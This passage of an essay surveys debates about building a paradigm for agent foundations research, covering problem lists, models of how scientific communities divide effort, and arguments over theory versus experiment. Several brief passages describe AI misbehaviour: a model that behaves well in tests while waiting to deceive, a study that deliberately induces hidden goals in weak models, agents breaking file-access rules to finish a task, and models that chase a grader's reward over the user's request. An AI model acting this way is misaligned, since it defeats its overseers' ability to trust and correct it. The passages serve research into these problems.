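Nora Ammann, who took part in the 2023 dialogue about the field's future, would keep some of this disagreement. Every scientific model leaves out detail, and researchers who do not yet understand agency cannot tell which details are safe to leave out. She therefore wants several groups to study agency with different methods, assumptions and background knowledge, and then compare their findings. The comparison only makes sense if the groups are asking much the same thing, so she favours a narrow set of leading questions. She also wants places where people with different approaches can meet.

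Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel bases a similar position on his view of how science advances. He thinks much of the progress comes from small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years. Outsiders find these groups hard to judge, because a group may have solved three parts of a problem but have no finished answer to show while it is stuck on the fourth. Groups that are mistaken or fraudulent can look the same. He estimates that 90–95% of academic work in science and engineering is irrelevant or bad in some way, and he calls that estimate conservative. He would therefore act like a venture capitalist and place many highly specific bets.

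Matt MacDermott pointed out that people have put few working hours into formalising agency, so their failure so far is weak evidence that it can't be done. He wanted many more people with varied expertise to try, hoping that a few would find something important. One of his ideas was to have a junior person who knows the alignment literature assist an established academic in a field such as information theory, reversing the usual training programme in which senior AI safety researchers teach newcomers. The junior person could catch errors that are well known inside AI safety, such as assuming that a trained AI must have the goal its trainers rewarded. Ammann thought it mattered more to give such academics a clear view of the problems. Gietelink Oldenziel added that academics have to believe a problem is tractable, interesting and suited to the methods they already know.

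In a related 2026 essay, Jonas Hallgren argued that a field needs people who carry ideas between specialists, as well as the specialists themselves. He draws on a model from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which new ideas mostly come from combining old ones. A society learns to eat ants, for example, only when someone combines the right stick, technique and way of processing them. This is more likely to happen in a large, well-connected population. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found something similar in a model of research. Mavericks, who avoid what others have tried, made followers more productive, and a mixture of the two did best in many research domains.

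Hallgren warns against connecting two fields by reducing one to the other. An economist who describes a market as nothing but individual decisions loses what made the market interesting. Hallgren would look for a structure that both fields share, as mathematicians do in the Langlands programme, which links number theory to geometry without reducing either to the other. His test is whether a researcher can still name something known in each field but not in the other. He also wants people to check their ideas in order of effort, with thought experiments before simulations and simulations before building anything.

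His own example is less developed than his method. He suggests that biologists' definitions of an agent and the utility functions used in AI are both versions of cybernetic control, in which a system uses feedback to stay near a target. He rates some of these claims as "trust me bro" level. The theorems that connect natural latents to condensation are a better example of translation, because they let researchers apply results from one theory to the other.

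### Whether to start from a list of problems

Thomas Kwa, commenting on the 2023 dialogue, was disappointed that the participants had discussed mentoring and grants without saying which technical problems mattered. In his view, a field gets a paradigm when researchers with many viewpoints come to share a sense of which problems are important, try many approaches, and find one that solves many of the problems. He thought that looking for newcomers with entirely new ideas, without having a view on which problems matter, showed "a level of helplessness that I think is unwarranted".

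Kwa gave examples of the problems he meant. One was to explain the goals of limited scope that people have all the time, such as buying milk without trying to secure the world's supply. Another was to find a mathematical model of an agent that keeps the good properties of a logical inductor and meets further requirements. He also wanted more study of agents with incomplete preferences, to learn how capable they can be and how willing to accept correction. He would then ask whether any existing approach, such as infra-Bayesianism, had solved enough to justify its complexity. He suspected that none had. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he agreed.

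The commenter aysja took the opposite view. Ammann had said that some people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose the connection to AI risk, and aysja replied that there should be more such people. Aysja argued that nobody yet knows what the basic concepts of agency are, so a list of problems would have to use concepts that may turn out to be wrong. Aysja also thought that emphasising the same problems would make everyone think alike, at a stage when the field needs a wide range of guesses. Aysja cited Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday as scientists whose open-ended exploration came before their theories.

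Shannon is a doubtful example, because telephone engineers already had the problem that he solved. But aysja's main point applies well to the field's existing lists. In the discussion *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment?*, one contributor listed open questions about agents, starting with what the right mathematical language is for talking about modularity and boundaries. A reply called this "ill-posed", because people can discuss boundaries in many mathematical frameworks. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research agendas to a list of core problems, which it describes as "noncanonical" and tied to one view of the field.

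A third commenter on the dialogue thought agent foundations should ask how stable goals are and whether a system can optimise strongly within limits. The commenter would leave the question of how to give an AI human goals to a different field, though people in the two fields should talk constantly. The commenter compared this to climate science, where researchers may choose their careers to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate. Problem lists often mix these two kinds of question. Separating them would give Ammann her narrow leading questions without requiring every project to show how it makes AI safer.

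In *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (August 2026), Gunnar Zarncke tried something like Kwa's proposal for the whole of AI alignment. He named eleven open problems, including embedded agency and trust in successors, and made a table of the research agendas that have produced evidence on each. He then tried to reduce every problem to a true-or-false proposition.

This forced Zarncke to split some of the problems. One example is debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. If both argue as well as possible and the judge is right about the point that finally decides the argument, the true side wins. But a single error by the judge can make a false claim win. A good debate procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge is sound, so he separated the two. He now asks both whether people's power to correct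 an AI will survive pressure and whether the channel they use to check it is free of interference.

The table showed little evidence on four problems, including trust in successors. Zarncke did not conclude that researchers had neglected them, because a gap might also mean that a problem no longer matters, that researchers describe their work in different terms, or that he had made a mistake.

Zarncke had written some of the propositions and arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A commenter who read the code objected that one result about debate covered only a single example, in which a wrong judge gives a wrong verdict, and that another consisted of trivial inequalities whose variable names mentioned debate. Zarncke conceded both points and explained that most of his axioms were hypotheses for others to check. On 22 August, sixteen days after publishing the list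 of eleven problems, he revised it in response to feedback. He no longer thought one of the problems offered a separate route that might bypass five others.

These corrections support Kwa's view, since people can find mistakes in a list only after someone has written it down. But the list also illustrates aysja's worry. On embedded agency, Zarncke proposes that a measured boundary between an agent and its environment is sound enough to identify "the real control locus". Researchers would have to agree on what that phrase means before they could judge whether the proposition is true. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from such an axiom, but not whether the axiom captures the original problem.

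A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggested that individual researchers should usually pick ideas by asking whether they are getting closer to understanding, but should occasionally ask whether those ideas could solve a problem that others recognise. The commenter also asked whether agent foundations could state problems whose solutions most of its researchers could verify, which is a stricter requirement than agreeing that a problem is important.

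### How much agreement helps a research community

Philosophers have used mathematical models to study how a research community should divide its effort. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines the moment when chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, for Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. At first, given the evidence, the phlogiston theory has a 51% chance of being right and Lavoisier's has 49%. Then Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the numbers. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, they all switch at once. Each of them is being reasonable, but the community would do better to keep some people on each theory while the evidence is so close.

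Kitcher works this out for two methods of finding the structure of a molecule. He assumes that at most one of them will succeed. If $n$ researchers use method $i$, its chance of success is

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited effort, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. With $N$ researchers in total, the community does best when the number on the better method is

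$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

Suppose there are 20 researchers, $k = 0.2$, and the methods have ultimate chances of 60% and 30%. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of finding the structure is 59%. The formula gives 11.7 researchers for the better method, so the best division is 12 on that method and 8 on the other, which raises the chance to 78.5%.

Ambition could produce much of this division without a plan. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 people use the better method, each has about a 3% chance of the prize. The first person to switch to the other method would have a 5% chance. People keep switching until nobody gains by it, which happens when 15 use the better method and 5 use the other. The community's chance of success is then 76%.

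Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Rogier De Langhe and Matthias Greiff think this hides a larger assumption, that all the researchers share one standard for which problems matter and what counts as solving them. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, simulated a field with several incompatible standards. Each researcher gives every standard a score and works under the one with the highest:

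$$\text{score} = \text{personal preference} + c \times \text{share of the field's output}$$

The number $c$ measures how much researchers gain from using the same standard as others. A school's score is a researcher's preference for it plus $c$ times its share of the output. Suppose someone's preference is 0.8 for a small school with 10% of the output and 0.5 for a large one with 70%. If $c$ is 0.25, the small school scores higher, 0.825 to 0.675. If $c$ is 0.75, the large school scores higher, 1.025 to 0.875, although this researcher likes it less.

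In simulations with 1,000 researchers and five standards, the schools stayed about the same size when $c$ was zero. When $c$ was 1 or more, one school took over completely and stayed dominant, and small differences at the start decided which one. When $c$ was 0.75, with new researchers replacing retiring ones, one school grew to more than 40% of the field and later lost its lead. De Langhe and Greiff treated all contributions as equally good, so they showed that a standard can win without being better, but not that bad standards tend to win.

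### When more communication makes a group less accurate

Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) examines how much researchers should know about one another's results. In his example, four doctors are choosing between an old treatment, which everyone understands, and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and only the two who favour it try it. The new treatment is better, but both doctors who try it get mildly discouraging results, which are 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better.

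If all four doctors see both discouraging results, even the most optimistic doctor's confidence in the new treatment drops from 66% to 46%. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. Each discouraging result had a 40% chance, so both occur 16% of the time. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to about 56% and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

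Zollman then ran simulations with larger groups, repeating each case 10,000 times. He compared groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, with groups where everyone saw everyone's results. Groups in a ring found the better treatment more often but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six researchers, four of the five most accurate had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

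*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) pointed out that the difference between the treatments was extremely small. The old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. A researcher would need about a million patients before this difference was twice the typical error in measuring it. If the new treatment worked 52.5% of the time, 1,600 patients would be enough.

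Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a range of values. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original 50.1%, the ring reached the right answer every time and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

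Limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data and theories that are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies. Researchers can be more stubborn, keep trying options they currently consider worse, or ask for more evidence before they settle a question. Each of these stops a group from giving up on a theory too early, without anyone having to ignore good data.

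Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that diversity of opinion matters mainly for hard problems. He adds that preserving it can slow agreement and split a community into hostile camps. Experiments give some support for the benefit of diversity. Several groups of volunteers searching for good solutions did better when they saw less of each other's work, but this result did not hold in general, and the volunteers were solving set puzzles with scores.

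### What the models imply for a field like agent foundations

Agent foundations has all the features that make quick agreement risky in Zollman's model. It has few researchers and few results, and nobody can easily tell which approach is better. If everyone drops a line of work after some early disappointments, no new evidence will appear to show they were wrong. This is a good reason to let a few people persist with an unpopular approach, though not for researchers to avoid each other's work. Alexander du Toit persisted with continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved it impossible.

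Kitcher's model gives less definite advice, because its advice depends on how much extra people improve a research programme's chance of success. Suppose four researchers, Scott Garrabrant's estimate of the field's average size, can choose between two approaches, each with a chance of success that approaches 45% as more people join. If the first people on an approach add the most, as in the formula above with $k = 0.2$, the four should split evenly, which gives them a 30% chance of success, compared with 25% if they all work on the same approach.

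Kitcher also considers approaches that make little progress until they have a critical mass of people. If each approach needs ten people to reach its full potential, his formula for this case gives the four researchers a 16% chance of success if they all work on one approach and 9% if they split up. Nobody knows which pattern fits agent foundations. A proof may need only one person with the right idea, but developing infra-Bayesianism has taken several people years of work. Spreading researchers across many approaches could therefore leave each approach with too few people.

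All these models also leave out much of what makes the field difficult. Zollman's doctors know what a cure looks like, and the better treatment is one of the two they already have. Researchers in agent foundations often can't agree on whether someone has made progress, and the right theory may be one nobody has thought of. The models therefore can't show whether the field should aim for a paradigm. At most they show how researchers might choose among the field's existing approaches, if they could tell when one succeeded.

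When success is hard to recognise, people may rely on what their colleagues seem to believe. Zollman illustrates the danger with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, then announces which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has heard three people say "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out the fourth person's evidence. The second and third may have been following the first, so their announcements add little. The fourth person says "red" too, and so does everyone after that, even if most of the marbles are blue.

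The group would have done better if people had shown their marbles. For researchers, the equivalent is explaining their arguments and failed attempts, not only saying which approach they favour. The meetings Ammann wants would help with this. They matter even more if different people must solve different parts of a question, because such a group has to pool its findings to answer the question at all (Angere and Olsson 2016).

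Translations between theories may also reduce the risk of settling on one standard by accident. De Langhe and Greiff assume that work under one standard is useless under another, but they mention that "gateways" between standards would change this. The theorems linking natural latents and condensation are such gateways. A researcher who prefers the less popular theory can still use results from the other, and so has less reason to switch just to join the larger group.

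### The costs on each side and what partial agreement would consist of

Too little agreement also leads to duplicated work. Gietelink Oldenziel complained in 2023 that many promising young people were wasting their energy reinventing the wheel. Duplication is useful when two people independently reach a theory they would otherwise have had no reason to trust, because their agreement is evidence for it. More often, someone spends months rediscovering what a textbook could have taught them, as Cole Wyeth did with imprecise probability.

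Separate approaches also make work hard to check. A person may need a year to learn a formalism well enough to judge a paper that uses it, and most people who have done so already believe in the approach. Funders who back many approaches then have trouble telling Gietelink Oldenziel's hidden experts from his false prophets. A shared standard would help, although a field that adopts the wrong one will reject good work that doesn't meet it.

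Newcomers face a similar difficulty. MacDermott said in 2023 that he knew of no good introduction he could send to an academic, and someone replying to the dialogue wanted a course so much that they would have worked through its syllabus alone. The posts under *Agent foundations* now include plenty of introductory material, such as a beginners' video series on infra-Bayesianism, a reading list for Vanessa Kosoy's agenda and an explainer on computational mechanics, which studies the patterns in a process's behaviour. But most of it introduces one approach at a time, so beginners have to choose an approach before they know enough to compare it with the others.

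The field could reduce these difficulties without agreeing on a theory. Researchers could start with a common vocabulary, which would not require them to settle what an agent is. It could use different names for things that now share one, such as an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and a physical system that behaves as if it had goals. Zarncke's distinction between a sound debate and a sound judge is a small example of how this helps, because two people who disagree can discover that they are talking about different problems.

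Agreed test cases would go further. A test case specifies what a theory should conclude in one situation but leaves open which concepts it uses to get there. This would give Kwa something to check approaches against without committing everyone to the same ideas in advance, which was aysja's worry. The field already has two candidates in the choice between the five- and ten-dollar bills and the bet on a distant digit of π. Both are precise enough that a mathematician could show that a theory fails them. Kwa's goals with a limited scope suggest a third, in which an agent sent to buy milk should stop once it has the milk and should not take extreme measures to make sure of getting it. Nobody has defined an extreme measure, so making this case precise would itself be progress. Because a theory could pass a few tests using special rules that explain nothing, a useful collection would need many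 varied cases, including some added after the theory was finished.

Researchers could then try the same cases in AIXI, infra-Bayesianism and other formalisms, and publish the failures along with the successes. They would learn which approaches handle which problems and where translating between approaches would be most valuable. A newcomer could start with a case that interested them and see how each approach deals with it. A list of tests would not give the field a paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense, which is a solved problem that others can imitate. But if someone solved several of the cases with one idea, even researchers who disagreed about other questions could recognize that it had worked.

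## The view that theory without experiments will not yield a paradigm

Test cases such as the two bills and the distant digit of π can show that a theory gives an agent bad advice, but they can't show that the theory describes any real system. Sceptics think agent foundations will not mature without checks against real systems, even if its researchers agree with one another.

The most detailed version of their argument comes from the anonymous commenter on *Agent foundations* who doubted that computation was a fair precedent for agency. The commenter, who does not work in AI safety, reasons roughly like this:

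1. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, there are vastly more that look just as good and fail to capture it.
2. People can tell good models from bad ones only by comparing them with observations.
3. Researchers in agent foundations do not make such comparisons.
4. So if they all came to agree on a theory, their agreement would be no reason to believe it.

The commenter adds that a model can resemble the right one without being nearly right, and quotes an old exchange about two imaginary groups of early astronomers. One group insists that the planets follow a simple rule, presumably circles, and the other says that nature is too messy for rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors work out how the planets move. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had answered that planetary motion happens to be easy to formalise. He said that people who want to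 know what makes a startup succeed would learn more by trying things, while theorists might spend a long time on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

Ngo has since changed his mind, writing in the same thread that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In 2026 he added in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, and that evidence from economics and politics can therefore improve theories of alignment. If he is right, the field has far more data available than it uses.

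The claim that only observation can sort good models from bad is older than this thread. Beren Millidge argued in *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) that mistakes accumulate in long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a 20-step argument is right only 36% of the time, and nobody can see where it went wrong. If an experiment exposes any mistake after every five steps, researchers can redo those five until they are right, and they complete the argument correctly in about 26 steps on average. Mathematical proofs are much more reliable than this, particularly when a computer checks them. But a proof doesn't show that its assumptions are true, and the sceptics mainly doubt the assumptions about what an agent is.

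Millidge also argues that when data are scarce, many theories fit them equally well, so a field moves from one theory to another without settling on any. It splits into schools, each with a charismatic founder whose followers fill in the details. The people involved find the constant debate and refinement of arguments exciting, but decades later little has changed. He sees this pattern in most of medicine before the 20th century and, more tentatively, in present-day high-energy physics, where new experimental evidence is very hard to get. If he is right about physics, a field can have this problem even when its researchers have great mathematical ability.

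Agent foundations fits this description in some ways. Scott Garrabrant names MIRI's three eras after people, and most current approaches have one or two founders. The theorems that connect natural latents and condensation fit it less well, because the schools Millidge describes never learn to use each other's results. However, these two approaches were not fully independent, since John Wentworth's work had influenced Sam Eisenstat's from the start.

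Millidge's historical examples support him less than he thinks. He points out that Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712, about a century before anyone understood the theory of such engines, and that general relativity may be the only major advance to come from reasoning alone. But he also discusses evolution, which follows from a few facts that people had always known, such as that children resemble their parents and that some organisms leave more offspring than others. Millidge thinks that people's failure to see this until the 19th century proves how badly they reason without fresh evidence. It also means that people had the data for thousands of years but lacked understanding, which is what Altair believes about agents. However, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the theory only after years of collecting specimens, so new observations may have helped them see what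 the old ones implied.

The commenter somewhat exaggerated how far Altair avoids observation. Altair had written that questions about experiments felt like someone asking why he hadn't soldered up a prototype. He replied that by "experiments" he did not mean all contact with reality. He never runs PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, but he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world. He plans to work out how to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims, so he is postponing the comparison with real systems. If Millidge is right, a theory developed this way can go wrong for years before anyone notices.

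### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell, another commenter, compared agent foundations to string theory, in which the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. Physicists would expect to see the strings directly only at the Planck scale, around $10^{-35}$ metres, which is far too small for any particle accelerator to probe. Drawing on criticisms by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, Showell argued that researchers in both fields have chosen subjects that experiments cannot reach, extreme energies in string theory and ideal superintelligent systems in agent foundations. He said both groups mainly fit their models to familiar things, such as known particles or human beings, and don't make predictions about them that could turn out false.

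Altair replied that he was not trying to build a theory of ideal superintelligence. He wanted to know "what the heck is up with agency at all??" and hoped for a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell answered that he had been describing the field's method, not its goal, and asked to see such a prediction. Altair said most of the field's leading researchers don't use that method either.

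Each of them is right about part of the field. AIXI and reflective oracles describe ideal agents with unlimited computing power, but natural latents and condensation are about concepts that any mind might use. Altair had already said that he did not yet have a theory to draw predictions from.

Other people in the thread disagreed about string theory itself. One said it fits everything physicists observe, and another objected that many string theories seem to do so, with no way to choose between them. Mitchell Porter explained that many versions contain the right kinds of particles, but typically also a lot of other things that nobody has seen. The real test is whether a version gives the measured masses of the particles and strengths of the forces. Those numbers are hard to calculate, but physicists are getting better at it. They could therefore rule out a version with measurements they already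 have.

Agent foundations could use old data in the same way. If a theory implied that no capable agent can have incomplete preferences, we would already have evidence against it, because many capable people seem to have them. Altair's decades of living among agents provide enough data for such a test, if the theory is definite enough to rule something out.

### Assumptions that nobody has stated

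Nobody can test a theory in this way without knowing what it assumes. In June 2026 Ian Sperber, who had begun working on alignment within the past year, complained that the assumptions in agent foundations are often hard to work out. Much of the writing reminded him of the continental philosophy he had studied at college, a mostly French and German tradition whose writers, he thinks, often leave their assumptions implicit. He compared it to the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who expressed ideas about language and desire in graphs and algebraic symbols. Sperber finds the symbols fun to decipher but thinks Lacan made his work look scientific without using scientific methods.

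One of Sperber's examples is Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. Critch starts with an employee who may or may not keep a good boundary between work and private life. Later he defines a boundary using a version of a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Sperber liked the original idea but worried that the mathematics gave unjustified precision to something inherently approximate.

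Measurements could show whether Critch's definition of a boundary fits cells. A biologist could treat a cell's membrane as the Markov blanket and estimate how much information about the inside gets past it. The definition allows for approximation, so only a large leak would mean that it does not fit.

Sperber proposes that researchers state their assumptions explicitly, ideally as axioms. He said he was not attacking agent foundations as such, and that he considered regulation to prevent the development of superintelligence far more important than either theoretical or experimental safety work. Some readers found his criticisms hard to reconcile, because he accused the field of being both too loose and too fond of formalism. Another reader listed several researchers, including Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who do not write in the style Sperber described.

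Expected utility theory is a good precedent for his remedy. Because completeness is one of the stated axioms, critics could ask whether a rational agent has to satisfy it, and Robert Aumann could work out what remains of the theory without it. But we can't learn from the axioms alone whether people or AI systems satisfy them.

### Whether the field lacks data or understanding

Altair thinks the field already has the data it needs but has not yet understood them. In most sciences, people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, but he believes that people who study AI know the laws and want to know their consequences. The laws include the mathematics of computation and the rules of learning algorithms, and one open question is what fraction of AI systems will seek power as a means to their other goals. He thinks the answers follow from what people already know, as a theorem follows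 from axioms. He also says that powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, and that existing AI models do not show the phenomenon he studies.

He is encouraged by cosmologists, who built a detailed theory of the early universe without being able to rerun it, and by nuclear physicists, who got the first reactors and bombs mostly right on the first try. But both groups relied on measurements. Cosmologists had telescopes, and the physicists had measured how uranium absorbs and releases neutrons before they built a reactor.

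The anonymous commenter pointed out that researchers can study two sorts of agent, people and current AI models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it may explain nothing about the first dangerous AI. The commenter quoted Nate Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. The commenter also said that researchers plainly do not know how closely real systems resemble agents. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and a useful theory would explain which.

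AI agents have improved greatly since Altair's post of August 2025. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment that agents work in, including the web, Android and software engineering. Researchers could use simulations like these to watch an agent pursue a goal without giving it access to real systems.

One of Altair's own questions is how to keep a strong optimiser within its intended domain, and researchers could already study a modest version of this question. They could give an agent a task in a simulated environment, forbid it from using some of the files it can reach, and record whether it obeys. If it broke the rule to finish the task, existing models would show at least a weak form of the phenomenon he wants to understand.

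A group of AI agents working together would also be a hard case for Altair's list of things that may or may not count as optimisers. Anyone who proposes a definition would have to say whether a hundred programs that exchange messages are one agent or a hundred, and experience with humans helps little with that. Altair is still right about some of his other questions. For example, nobody can yet watch a superintelligence decide whether to trust a smarter successor.

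Experiments on today's agents also have to reveal something about stronger ones. *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates the problem with a parable about a fraudulent investment company. Its spokesperson tells people to ignore elaborate theories and look at the evidence that every investor so far has received 144% of their money back after two years. An honest fund and a fraud that has not yet collapsed could both have this record, so anyone who expects the payments to continue is relying on a theory about the company. Similarly, an AI that behaves well in every test may be trustworthy, or it may be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

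Inspecting a model's internals is a form of observation that can expose deception, much as an audit can expose fraud. Millidge suggests a similar approach, in which researchers deliberately produce deception and hidden goals in weak models, which they can inspect completely, and then look for a theory that extends to stronger ones. He admits that this might fail. If the results did not carry over, and people could not contain a superintelligence long enough to study it, he thinks they would have to work out a general theory from whatever evidence they had and hope to get it right the first time.

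People discussing Sperber's post disagreed about how likely the results are to carry over. One thought that present systems give useful information about which of the many possible kinds of superintelligence people will build, and therefore about which kind theorists should study. Another replied that an advanced AI might invent a completely different kind of AI.

### Whether a field can be partly empirical

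*Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a sequence of LessWrong posts by Fernand0 from June 2026, rejects the mixture of theory and experiment that many people in this dispute recommend. Fernand0 defines agent foundations as the attempt to understand agency by reasoning alone. On that definition, if the textbooks of the future contain a self-contained set of concepts and proofs about agency, the field is possible and does not need experiments, just as nobody improves the theory of what is computable by building a computer. Otherwise, there is no such field, and experimenters should work on whatever real questions people had confused with it.

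Fernand0 describes several ways the field might not exist. Its central question might be meaningless. It might combine unrelated questions, as if someone around 1800 had looked for one explanation of the blue of the sky, the blue of a gemstone and the use of blue as a symbol of death in German Romanticism. Or agency might make sense only as part of some larger theory. Fernand0 says that in any of these cases it wouldn't make sense to say that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding.

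*Bunk in AF* (agent foundations), a post in the same sequence, is about why people might seem to agree on this compromise when they don't. One argument is that the field contains bunk, that some of this bunk would be more valuable with more empirical grounding, and that the field therefore needs more empirical grounding. Alice thinks agent foundations is possible without experiments, and Bob thinks it does not really exist. Both accept the premises, so they would seem to agree if asked only about those. Alice expects a young field to have failures, and thinks some of them could become good experimental research if people stopped treating them as agent foundations. Bob thinks the failures discredit the whole field, and that experiments could rescue the few valuable parts. But both reject the conclusion, because Alice thinks the field needs no data and Bob thinks there is no field to ground.

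In *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, Fernand0 also considers how someone might prove Bob right. A note at the top says the post is incoherent because it is undergoing a major revision. The idea comes from Kant's attack on proofs of God's existence. In Fernand0's summary, Kant held that there are only three ways to define God, which differ in how much they assume about the universe, and that none has enough content to support a proof. To refute agent foundations in the same way, someone would list every level of abstraction at which agency could be defined and show that none of those definitions is rich enough for the proofs researchers in the field want.

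Fernand0 uses computation to illustrate the levels. The most abstract level is what a Turing machine can compute at all. The next levels are classes of computational difficulty, then what is practical to compute in our universe, and finally what a physical computer does. One can find the level of a proposed solution to alignment by asking how different the universe could be before the solution stopped working.

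So far this is only a plan. Fernand0 says the list of concepts is far from complete, and that it is unclear how anyone could be satisfied that it was. This is a serious obstacle, because the refutation would have to cover definitions nobody has thought of yet. Logicians had the same difficulty with the Entscheidungsproblem until they defined precisely what a method is. Fernand0 thinks the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it might point to unexplored directions.

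The either-or claim depends heavily on Fernand0's definition of a paradigm as a self-contained network of concepts and proofs. Under that definition, no field that needs observations has a paradigm. This excludes Newton's physics and Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity, which are standard examples of paradigms in Kuhn's sense.

Even the theory of computation has benefited from observation. In 1947 George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which finds the best plan within a set of constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. The possible plans form a shape with many corners, and the method moves from corner to corner until it cannot find a better one. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems in which it visits every corner, of which there can be $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion, with just 50 variables. Yet people who used the method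 found that it was fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng set out to explain this observation in the early 2000s, and proved that after slight random changes to the numbers in any problem, a version of the method is fast on average.

Fernand0 is right that experiments do not make a theorem any truer, but they can help researchers decide which definitions to use and which theorems to prove. The sceptics mostly criticise these choices. Fernand0 accepts that deciding which parts of a theory are worth pursuing could be valuable, but counts it as work outside the field proper. Researchers would still need someone to do that work, even if it falls outside the field.

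Some fields combine mathematics and experiment throughout. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a field is emerging around the question of how neural networks learn, and proposes the name "learning mechanics". It would be a mathematical theory that starts from first principles, uses well-tested approximations and closely predicts experimental results. If the study of agents developed in the same way, both Alice's claim that it needs no data and Bob's claim that there is nothing to study would be wrong.

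### Predictions that an experiment could check

Cole Wyeth responded to Showell's challenge with a prediction based on AIXI's rule that each extra bit halves a program's weight. He had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of programs weighted this way, even without extra training for the task, and he reported that they apparently are.

An experimenter could compare a language model's probabilities with the ideal ones over thousands of simple sequences. For example, suppose a 10-bit program prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, and a 14-bit program prints the same first ten digits and then only 1s. After ten digits, the shorter program has $2^4 = 16$ times the weight of the longer one. An ideal predictor that considered only these two programs would therefore give a 16/17 chance, or about 94%, that the next digit is 0.

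Wyeth called the evidence "very loose". Any system that is good at spotting patterns would probably do fairly well, so a better experiment would compare AIXI's weighting with other ways of favouring simple patterns. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the experimenter would have to choose a language in advance to avoid picking whichever one fitted best. Even a perfect match would be evidence only about the model's beliefs, not its goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has the same limitation. It proves that one can recover a world model from the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent.

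*Physics of RL* makes a prediction about the goals an AI learns during reinforcement learning. The AI might learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it might learn to work out what will earn a reward and do that. In the post's simple mathematical model, reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied. If there are 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind earns rewards on 1% of the tasks, while reward-seeking can earn them on every task. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it can still outcompete the tricks if the tasks are varied enough. This is a mathematical theory of how an agent gets its goals, though some people may not count it as agent foundations.

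To test the theory, researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, using the same total amount of computation for each copy. They could then give each copy a new task, tell it that the grader will reward something other than what the user asked for, and see whether it does what the user asked or what the grader rewards. If the copies trained on 1,000 kinds of task were no more likely than the others to do what the grader rewards, that would count against the theory.

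## Whether agency has a compact theory to be found

Most hopes for a paradigm assume that agency has a compact theory, by which I mean a short set of definitions from which useful results follow about many kinds of agent, including people, companies and AI systems. Alex Altair's founding definition, the convergence that Abram Demski has begun to suspect and the hoped-for successor to expected utility theory all require such a theory. If agents have too little in common, no such theory exists, and researchers could agree on their problems, meet every year and test their ideas carefully without ever finding one.

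### Whether intelligence is more like momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo gave the classic statement of this dispute in September 2018, when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality". People have argued about it ever since without quite agreeing on what the disagreement is, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate.

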